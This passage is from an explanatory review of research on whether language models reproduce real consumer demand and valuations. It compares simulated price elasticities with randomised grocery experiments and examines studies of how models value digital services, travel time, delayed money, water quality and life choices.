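| Before the experiment | -1.63 | -2.05 |
| During the experiment | -1.97 | **-0.34** |
| Before, allowing for promotions | -1.03 | -1.17 |
| During, allowing for promotions | -1.08 | **-0.32** |

Only the figures in bold come from prices set at random. The two groups of stores had fairly similar results before the experiment, so differences between their customers are unlikely to explain the gap.

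The gap between the two elasticities can determine whether a price increase raises or lowers revenue. A 10% increase would reduce sales by about 3% if the elasticity is -0.34 and by about 20% if it is -1.97. (These figures multiply the elasticity by the price change, which is exact only for tiny changes. The fitted equation gives 17% in the second case.) If a shop that sells 1,000 jars of pasta sauce at $3 raised the price to $3.30, it would sell about 966 jars in the first case and about 803 in the second. Its revenue would rise from $3,000 to about $3,190 in the first case and fall to about $2,650 in the second.

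### Why ordinary sales data give a different answer

Shops do not change prices at random. Before the experiment, 93% of the chain's price changes came from temporary promotions. A promotion may also involve an advertisement, a sign or a better place on the shelf, any of which can raise sales by itself. If a 10% price cut raises sales by 3% and the advertising and display add another 17%, an analyst who sees only prices and sales would attribute the full 20% to the price cut.

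The advertising and displays that come with low prices in a shop make real demand look too steep. Gui and Toubia found the same kind of confounding in language models, where an assumed rise in Pepsi's price had the opposite effect and made simulated demand look too flat.

Promotions cannot be the whole explanation. When Bray and colleagues allowed for them, the elasticity in the control stores was still about three times the experimental one. Shops may also cut prices just before demand rises, or when customers are paying more attention to prices. Staff may also have moved a product to eye level, which sales records would not show. Bray and colleagues offer these explanations but call them speculative.

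They also tried the usual remedy, an instrument, which is something that affects sales only through the price. Using the chain's price in distant stores or the previous week's price as the instrument left most of the gap. Wholesale prices and producer costs had too little influence on shelf prices to be useful.

If most published elasticities contain this error, a model trained on them would probably repeat it. It would probably give an elasticity near -2 if asked, as an expert, how pasta sales respond to price. The literature may also underreport inelastic demand (an elasticity between 0 and -1). Several researchers told Bray and colleagues that they had discarded analyses showing inelastic demand because such results are harder to publish.

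A language model could also learn from the same literature to make elasticity roughly proportional to price, a pattern that the logit formula produces for products with few buyers. The formula multiplies the price coefficient by the price and by the share of people who do not buy the product, which is close to one when few people buy it. With a coefficient of -0.5, the elasticity is about -1 for a $2 product and -4 for an $8 one, regardless of who buys them. *Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models* (Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that many mixed logits have a similar problem, with elasticities that depend almost entirely on the product's own price. Two logit studies can therefore agree partly because they use the same formula, even if one surveyed people and the other surveyed a language model.

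### Doubts about the experiment

The experimental figure has critics too. The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the paper, whose newer title says "does not reproduce" instead of "cannot reproduce". In The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, Lars Roemheld calculates that if a whole chain faced an elasticity of -0.34, raising prices by 20% would reduce its sales volume by about 7% but increase its revenue by about 12%. Its net profit margin might rise from 2–3% to 13–15%. Roemheld finds it implausible that a chain would forgo so much profit, since grocers compete hard and earn little.

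This is a serious objection, but it also counts against the ordinary estimates. Under the standard rule for a seller of a single product, the most profitable gross margin is one divided by the size of the elasticity. An elasticity of -2 therefore implies a margin of 50%, but Roemheld cites gross margins of 20–25% for a typical grocer, which would fit an elasticity of -4 or -5. An elasticity of -0.34 is even harder to explain, because raising the price would always increase profit, but grocers' margins don't support -2 either.

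Bray and colleagues give two reasons why a shop might charge less than the rule suggests. Cheap pasta brings in customers who also buy other things, and a customer annoyed by high prices may never come back. The experiment would miss much of this because it raised some prices and lowered others, so, as Roemheld points out, the cost of a typical basket may hardly have changed. The figure of -0.34 may therefore be right for a change in one product's price but badly wrong for a general increase.

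Roemheld also asks whether staff always charged the assigned prices, whether cheap products ran out, and whether shoppers noticed price changes that weren't marked with a sign. If shoppers didn't notice, the result would be less general but not wrong, since customers who overlook a price increase do keep buying.

The anonymous second reviewer argues that the gap need not be an error in the sales data, because elasticity usually varies along a demand curve and the experiment changed which prices customers saw. This probably explains only part of the gap, since Bray and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at experimental prices above and below the usual level. Demand is also less elastic at low prices on a straight or logit demand curve, so ordinary data full of discounts should have given the smaller elasticity. The reviewer agrees that the gap is large enough to need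 further explanation.

*Price Experimentation* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) shows that random prices can also mislead on online platforms where buyers can switch between goods in the two price groups. A standard experiment there can lead a firm to change its prices in the wrong direction and reduce its profits. Bray and colleagues' estimate, however, hardly changed when they accounted for the prices of competing products. A 1994 grocery experiment by Hoch and colleagues also found an elasticity of -0.33 for whole categories, compared with -1.06 in ordinary data, which makes it less likely that Bray and colleagues' result was a fluke.

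### Fitting simulated customers to H&M sales

*LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* uses purchases as its benchmark. It covers 100 trouser products that H&M sold online in the year from September 2018, each at five or more prices. The researchers grouped H&M's customers by age, purchase frequency, usual price and favourite product category, and turned the 50 largest groups into personas. GPT-5-mini was given each persona with a product's description and photograph, and estimated the probability of purchase at each price. A 51st persona, which never buys, represents visitors with no interest in the product.

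The probability that any one visitor buys is a weighted average over the personas:

q = α₁ × q₁ + α₂ × q₂ + … + α₅₀ × q₅₀

The rest of the weight goes to the persona that never buys. If N visitors see the product and each independently buys with probability q, the number of sales follows a binomial distribution. The researchers chose N and the weights to fit real sales of 60 products, then predicted daily sales of the other 40.

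They also tested a calibrated version, which adjusts each of GPT-5-mini's probabilities before averaging:

ln[q′ / (1 − q′)] = a + b × ln[q / (1 − q)]

The number a raises or lowers all the probabilities, and b widens or narrows the differences between them. The order stays the same, so each persona keeps the same favourite product. The same sales data determine a and b.

There were two baselines. One kept the personas but replaced GPT-5-mini with a logistic formula, whose inputs were the price and numerical summaries of the persona, text and picture. The other was a simple normal distribution based on the product and price, without personas. Averaged over ten random divisions of the products, the results were:

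| Method | Error of the predicted distribution (CRPS) | Average error in daily sales | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, calibrated | 0.94 | 1.38 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5-mini, uncalibrated | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.87 |
| Logistic formula with personas | 0.99 | 1.44 | 1.86 |
| Normal distribution | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.86 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a whole predicted distribution with what happened, and lower is better. The calibrated version scored 5% better than the logistic formula and 21% better than the normal distribution on this measure, and about 4% to 5% better than both on the other two. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of the small leads may be due to chance.

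Without calibration, GPT-5-mini did no better than the logistic formula, and its root mean squared error was slightly higher than the normal distribution's. The uncalibrated version still used weights fitted to H&M's sales, so the study does not show how well the model's own probabilities would have predicted demand. The study's results fit the view that model answers become useful after correction, though the gain over a method without a language model was small.

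The H&M results are weaker evidence about the effect of price. The prices were historical, and the study reports no randomisation. A fashion retailer may discount trousers because the season is ending or because they are selling badly. The accuracy scores also cover all differences in sales, so a method could score well by identifying which trousers are popular, even if it wrongly predicted how customers react to a discount.

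The calibration matters here because it can change the slope of demand as well as its level. In the paper's sample reply, one persona's probability of buying a pair of jeans falls from 95% at $11.99 to 64% at $19.99. With invented values of a and b, the same reply gives very different elasticities over that range:

| Calibration | Probability at $11.99 | Probability at $19.99 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
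| None | 95% | 64% | -0.8 |
| a = -4, b = 1 | 26% | 3% | -4.1 |
| a = -4, b = 0.5 | 7% | 2% | -2.2 |

Historical sales partly determine how sensitive the simulated customers are to price. If discounts coincided with advertising, the calibrated simulator could have the same error that Bray and colleagues found in grocery data.

The paper's pricing test cannot detect this problem, because nobody knows how many trousers H&M would have sold at other prices. The researchers therefore fitted their calibrated simulator to 60 products and treated it as the truth. A second simulator, trained on about 73 observations generated by the first, chose prices that earned over 90% of the best possible expected revenue. This shows that the method learns quickly if its assumptions hold, but the prices might still have done poorly with H&M's customers.

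### Simulated elasticities and real ones

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of a language model's elasticities with those measured by randomizing prices in real shops. The delivery experiment in *Agentic Economic Modeling* used real orders, but it tested delivery features rather than prices. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) simulates both sellers and buyers, and reports demand elasticities of 2.58 for price-sensitive buyers and 0.76 for indifferent ones, in absolute value. It checks these figures against the general rule that price-sensitive people react more strongly to price, but almost any pair of numbers with the larger one for price-sensitive buyers would pass that check.

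Kim and colleagues come closest, with their comparison of simulated supermarket shoppers and Walmart sales. The following table puts their figures next to others, using the simple rule for a 10% price increase:

| Estimate | Elasticity | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 40 supermarket products (Gui and Toubia, 2023 version) | -0.14 | 1% |
| Random grocery prices (Bray and colleagues) | -0.34 | 3% |
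| Walmart sales (cited by Kim and colleagues) | -0.70 | 7% |
| Simulated shoppers (Kim and colleagues) | -1.09 | 11% |
| Ordinary grocery prices (Bray and colleagues) | -1.97 | 20% |
| Average of published studies (cited by Kim and colleagues) | -2.62 | 26% |

How realistic GPT-4's demand looks depends on the benchmark. Gui and Toubia judged it far too insensitive to price because supermarket studies find median elasticities of about -1.8 to -3. GPT-4's elasticity of -0.14 is much closer to -0.34. Confounding is still a problem, however, because of the invented prices for Pepsi, and the two studies covered different products. A simulated shopper who ignored price would have an elasticity of 0, which is also fairly close to -0.34, so an average near that figure is weak evidence of realism. The diaper study's elasticity of about -8 is far from every figure in the table.

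Kim and colleagues' rule-based shopper, which uses no language model, has an elasticity of -0.87, also within the range they chose. When they changed the prices of whole categories instead of single products, the simulated elasticity was -0.21, outside the real range of -0.27 to -0.81. The simulated response to price also depends heavily on the persona. In their separate shelf tests, three recent models did not detectably react to price until the prompt described a shopper on a budget. Their elasticities then ranged from -2.28 for Qwen3.8-Flash to -5.64 for GPT-6 Luna.

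Matching real purchases in other respects does not settle the question. When the personas included a household's past purchases, the categories in its simulated basket appeared in an average of 29.1% of its later real trips. A list drawn from the same purchase rates without a language model reached 30.7%. In Russian data, the simulated shoppers reproduced which groups of customers buy more alcohol but nearly reversed the pattern for the retailer's own brands (correlation -0.81).

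Researchers could base a harder test on the grocery experiment. They would offer simulated shoppers the same kinds of cheese and pasta at prices up to 20% above or below normal, first with plain price tags and then with the lower prices advertised as promotions. If the simulated shoppers behaved like the chain's customers, they would react weakly to the plain tags and much more strongly to the promotions. A model that had only learned the published elasticity would produce a figure near -2 both times.

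## Whether models have learned values or only prices

A model that gives a sensible willingness to pay may be repeating a price from its training data, just as a model that gives an elasticity near -2 may be repeating a published figure. Advertisements, product pages and reviews contain many prices but much less direct evidence of the most people would pay, though complaints and recommendations offer hints. If models have learned only prices, their valuations should look reasonable for goods that have a price and become unreliable for things that don't.

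### What a price reveals about a buyer

When someone buys a jar of pasta sauce for $3, it must be worth at least $3 to her, but the receipt would be the same whether it was worth $3.10 or $12. The price is therefore only a lower bound on a buyer's willingness to pay. It is an upper bound for a shopper who considered the jar and didn't buy it, but sales records don't include her. The price gives no information about what the jar is worth to people who never noticed it.

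The gap between price and value can be large. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) gives preliminary estimates that the average American spends $31 a month on video and audio streaming and gets a further $166 of benefit from it, which economists call consumer surplus. A model that treated spending as value would miss more than four fifths of the total value. The gap is even wider for generative AI. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that Americans gained about $97 billion of surplus from it in 2024, when the main suppliers earned roughly $7 billion in revenue.

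However, WTP also depends on prices elsewhere, as with the second-hand course books. If every shop sells the sauce for $3, a model with realistic valuations and a model that only remembers prices may both answer $3. The $1,000 that text-davinci-003 offered for a Surface laptop fits either explanation. The two hypotheses differ more in other cases:

| What the model has to value | If it knows only prices | If it knows people's values |
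|---|---|---|
| A product with a known price | An answer near the price | Often also near the price, but higher when the buyer has no alternative |
| A feature never sold separately | The price gap between products with and without it, or a guess | What people would give up for it, which may be more or less than the gap |
| Something without a price | A number borrowed from elsewhere, such as a wage or a figure in the question | A number close to people's, which stays put when those other figures change |

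Product features are a weaker test than they seem, because a model can work out what many of them are worth from prices alone. If two laptops differ only in 8 gigabytes of memory and cost $1,000 and $1,200, the extra memory costs $25 a gigabyte. Even GPT-4o's realistic value for a built-in projector, which no laptop had, could reflect the price of a small standalone projector. New toothpaste flavours are harder to value this way, because there is no market price for avoiding pancake flavour, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly gave that flavour a positive value.

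### Free digital services

Facebook charges its users nothing, so a model can't copy its price. Researchers measure people's willingness to accept, the payment they would need to go without Facebook for a month. *LLM Time Machines*, a 2025 working paper by Collis, Eggers and Brynjolfsson, compares GPT-4 Turbo's answers with eight surveys of about 1,500 Americans each, conducted between 2016 and 2024. The respondents had a real chance of losing access and getting the money. For each year, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo personas that matched the respondents' demographics, offered each persona a payment, and recorded whether it accepted. They found no significant difference between the median valuations of people and the model.

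This looks like strong evidence for learned values, but recall could also explain it. The researchers published their 2016 and 2017 results in 2019, about four years before GPT-4 Turbo came out. Their published median was $37.76 a month. A model that had memorized a figure of around $40 and adjusted it slightly each year might have passed. The six later surveys are a better test, provided their results were not public when OpenAI trained the model.

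The test was also fairly lenient. The interval around the $37.76 ran from $27.19 to $51.97, so a model could miss the human estimate by a quarter without differing significantly from it. Matching the median also doesn't show that a model matches the rest of the distribution. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2026) found that Americans would need to be paid an average of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, but the median was $11.40. A model that matched this median could still miss most of the total value, which goes to a minority of heavy users.

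The median is still the safest statistic to compare. GPT-4 Turbo answered with a single digit, 0 to keep Facebook or 1 to quit, at a temperature of 1.5. The temperature affects the spread of the answers, but not the payment at which a persona is equally likely to keep Facebook or quit.

They also suggest using models to value digital services in years when nobody surveyed people. That would be useful for economic statistics, and Brynjolfsson says the main interest is in how values change rather than their exact level. But researchers have no survey results from those years to check the models' answers against.

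Enriquez, Kazinnik and Nguyen (2024) registered a study of a wider range of goods, *LLM Agents Predicting the Valuation of Goods*. They planned to give models the characteristics and some of the valuations of respondents to a survey by Coyle and Nguyen, and have the models predict how much money each person would accept to give up services such as Facebook. They would then repeat this with new goods and new respondents. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), which appears to come from this project, reports that detailed information beyond demographics made the predictions significantly more accurate. Fine-tuning and retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant data and adds it to the prompt, improved them further. Accuracy varied between goods and between groups of people.

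These results do not distinguish between the hypotheses. If a respondent wants $500 to give up online search and $200 to give up maps, a model can predict that she would want a lot for email too, without having learned what email is worth to anyone else. But a model that had learned the exact average value of email would still need personal details to predict her answer. An earlier plan for the project, in the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2025), included two tests that would be more informative, one using goods that no survey had covered and the other a comparison with total purchases.

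### An hour on the road

Transport planners need to know what drivers would pay to save an hour, for instance when deciding whether a new road is worth its cost. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank 13 ways of making a trip. The options came from a 2001 survey of people by Calfee and colleagues, and differed in cost, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. The prompt gave the driver's sex, age, education, hourly wage and reason for travelling. The researchers collected 60 rankings for each combination of these details.

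The analysis used a rank-ordered logit, which treats each ranking as a series of choices: the best of 13 options, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on. With the original 2001 costs, the value of an hour (the weight on time divided by the weight on cost) averaged $7.92, within the human range of $6.02 to $10.56 after adjustment for inflation.

GPT-4o valued time more at higher incomes, but the effect was weak. As the wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the value it placed on an hour rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. The implied income elasticity of about 0.2 is lower than in studies of people. The model was not taking a fixed share of the wage, because the share fell from 45% to 18%. It valued time on leisure trips about 13% less than time on business trips, and commuting time about the same as business travel time. This order resembles people's, but the effect of income hardly varied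 with the purpose of the trip, whereas it does vary for people.

Yan and colleagues then drew up a new set of costs based on current Californian tolls and scaled it up and down, leaving the travel times unchanged. Their regressions imply the following values for a woman in her twenties with a degree and a wage of $25, travelling on business:

| Average price of an hour saved among the options | GPT-4o's value of an hour |
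|---|---|
| $6.60 (2001 survey) | $8.00 |
| $9.70 | $10.90 |
| $19.40 | $20.10 |
| $29.10 | $27.60 |
| $38.80 | $34.10 |
| $48.50 | $43.00 |

The value follows the prices in the question. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose GPT-4o ranked the options in the same order after the researchers multiplied every cost by k. The fitted logit would then have a cost coefficient k times smaller and an unchanged time coefficient, so

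value of an hour = time coefficient / (cost coefficient / k) = k × the old value

Every cost in the $48.50 set is five times the corresponding cost in the $9.70 set. If a driver had a fixed value of time, the value implied by their responses would be the same in both sets. If they instead ranked the options the same way in both, the implied value would be five times as high in the $48.50 set. GPT-4o's value rose almost fourfold.

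Yan and colleagues count this sensitivity as human-like because people's estimated values also rise with the trade-offs that a survey offers, but they don't compare the sizes of the two effects. Unless people's values also rise about fourfold, the match at $7.92 depends on the use of the 2001 costs, and the result favours the view that the model takes a number from the question. The sensitivity also counts against simple recall, since a model recalling a published value of time should have given that value each time.

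### Waiting for money

Choices between money now and more money later are a useful test because people often write about saving and borrowing. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum one to 36 months later. The tokens were an invented currency, which avoided differences between national ones. The larger sum included interest at a yearly rate of 5% to 200%. The researchers asked in 22 languages and put each option first half the time.

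GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the later sum about equally often whether the interest rate was 5% or 200%, whereas people wait more often when the reward for waiting is larger. The model picked the larger of two sums due on the same date, so it could compare amounts, but when the dates differed it favored the earlier sum regardless of the amounts offered. Goli and Singh therefore didn't estimate a discount rate for it.

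For GPT-4, they calculated the present value of a sum r that arrives in d months as

r / (1 + δ)^(d/12)

where δ is the yearly discount rate, and a higher rate means less patience. When they repeated the test in English with US dollars, δ was 1.188, so $100 in a year was worth about $46 now. The human studies they cite for comparison found rates of 0.04 to 0.3, which put the same $100 at $77 to $96. GPT-4 would usually have turned down a doubling of its money in a year.

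Neither hypothesis predicts this error. Interest rates are in effect the price of waiting, and the rates people read about are mostly far below 100%. A model that had learned only this price should have been patient, perhaps more so than people. Recalling the many published discount rates would also have produced a lower figure. GPT-4's training data presumably included plenty of discussion of the trade-off, yet the model still got its size badly wrong. This is evidence against the view that frequent discussion alone produces realistic values.

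GPT-4 did better on a difference between groups. Speakers of languages such as German, which can describe the future in the present tense, tend to save more than speakers of languages such as English. GPT-4 was also slightly more patient in languages like German. As with laptops and income groups, a model could get the direction of a difference right without getting the level right.

When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 chose the later option 34.5% of the time, up from 16%, which was closer to people's choices but still too impatient. Goli and Singh recommend using models to suggest reasons behind people's choices, which researchers can then test, rather than to measure preferences. Both models are now old, but *EconEvals* (2025) applies a similar test to newer ones, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It adds a version that states the interest rate the model should use, which helps separate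 impatience from arithmetic mistakes.

### Clean water and long lives

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) tested six models on better water quality, which has no market price. They used a published survey in which households vote on whether to pay a yearly tax for it. The models advised a household with a stated income how to vote at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, rather than imitating respondents. The researchers could therefore treat some answers as mistakes regardless of how people would respond, such as recommending a lower payment for a policy that delivers all the benefits of another and more.

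Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes in all 600 votes of the first round, including at $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. When the researchers asked it for the highest acceptable tax instead, its median answers were only $575 to $1,650, even though they had raised the household's income to $100,000. That is not a consistent valuation. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did much better. They recommended yes less often as the tax rose and valued nearby water above distant water. For a household on $75,000, their yearly values were:

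| Improvement | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level better, own area | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
| At least Level 2 (good), own area | $492 | $1,808 | $3,156 |
| At least Level 3 (less good), own area | $217 | $1,220 | $1,184 |
| One level better, distant area | $165 | $462 | $925 |

Across all the scenarios, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human ones, and Terra's about six times. The proportions between scenarios were much closer. The Level 2 policy was valued at 1.56 times the one-level improvement in people's answers and 1.57 times in Sonnet 5's. The distant improvement was valued at 52% of the local one in people's answers, 40% in Sonnet 5's and 57% in Terra's. But Sonnet 5's value for the Level 3 policy was slightly above its value for the one-level improvement, while people's was well below.

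The models may have learned which improvements matter more to people without learning how many dollars those improvements are worth. But Alexander and Kling point out that a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a reduction for distance, would pass the same tests. The models' values rose at least in proportion to income, which fits such a rule, whereas people's values usually rise much more slowly. The models were also acting as advisers, so their high values might reflect a view of what households should pay.

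The best evidence that models have learned values comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of short life stories, asked which life they would prefer for themselves, and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs. They randomly varied details such as household income and age at death so they could calculate how much income a longer life or an easier job was worth.

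When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it valued a longer life about 45% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 30% less. Neither gap was statistically significant. The researchers also estimated the value of everything else in each of 28 basic stories, such as family, friendships and career. GPT-5.4's values rose one for one with the human values, which explained 84% of their variation. Knowing prices would help little in valuing a happy marriage or a life of volunteering, so this match favours learned values over learned prices, at least for averages.

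The agreement depended on whether GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering. When it did, it predicted people's choices slightly better, but it valued a longer life more than twice as much as people did. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs may depend more on feeling than on deliberation. Reasoning had brought GPT-4 closer to people on patience, and in the water study it multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's stated maximum by 2.8. If a model has absorbed people's values, researchers still don't know in advance which way of answering will reveal them.

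### When a match may be recall

If a valuation study is in the training data, a model may repeat its results. This problem, called leakage, can make a model seem to have learned values when it is only repeating an estimate of them. Leakage matters most when the model's answers match people's. The water survey's human results came out in 2023, but the models gave much higher values, so they are very unlikely to be repeating those results.

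One control is to use human data that could not have been in the model's training set. In the toothpaste pilot, the training data ended before the benchmark study appeared. Abdel Haq and colleagues questioned GPT-5.4 before publishing their human results. This rules out recall of those particular numbers, but not of older research on the same subject. Economists have long estimated the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and GPT-5.4 was probably trained on some of that work. That work would less easily explain the close match on friendships and careers.

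Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, also used unpublished data, from 561 people in the UK who each made 18 choices about home heating, such as between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump. The options differed in cost and in things without a clear price, such as carbon emissions and how long the building work would disrupt the home. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 and judged the models' overall performance too poor for practical use, although DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate, predicted 77% of choices on average.

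Leakage can't explain that 77% accuracy, but the model could have reached it by using information in the prompt. Including a respondent's earlier choices helped most, and someone who has chosen a gas boiler five times will probably choose it again. Accuracy also doesn't show how much the model would pay to shorten building work by a week. Despite its clean data, the study therefore gives little reason to prefer either hypothesis.

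Other controls have their own weaknesses. Invented features, such as pancake toothpaste, work only until someone publishes the results, because later models may be trained on them. Alexander and Kling left out the published name of the water-quality scale, but they acknowledge that a model could still identify the survey or have learned from the literature what pattern the answers should follow. Changing the numbers in a question, as Yan and colleagues did with tolls, also helps. It can reveal a remembered answer, which stays the same when it should change, and a borrowed one, which shifts with numbers that should make no difference.

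A good fit can also come from flexibility. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, measure this by generating many artificial patterns of demand, giving a prediction method examples from each one, and checking how well it learns the pattern. Its restrictiveness is

average error of the method / average error of a simple baseline

A restrictiveness value near 0 means the method could have fitted almost any of the patterns, so fitting real data well is weak evidence that it contains knowledge of real buyers. An AI agent that wrote and ran its own code was less restrictive than three standard logit models for market shares and price elasticities. The agent also predicted real cereal shares better, though it could use information about individual products that the logit models lacked.

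This is a reason for caution about models fine-tuned or calibrated on human choices, which may have learned the values from the new data. It is less of a concern for GPT-5.4's life choices or GPT-4 Turbo's valuations of Facebook, because the researchers did not train those models on the human answers. Researchers can still make the match look closer than it is by trying many prompts and keeping the one that best matches people. Alexander and Kling reduced this risk by fixing their scoring rule and recording their predictions about income and the size of the region before the second round of votes.
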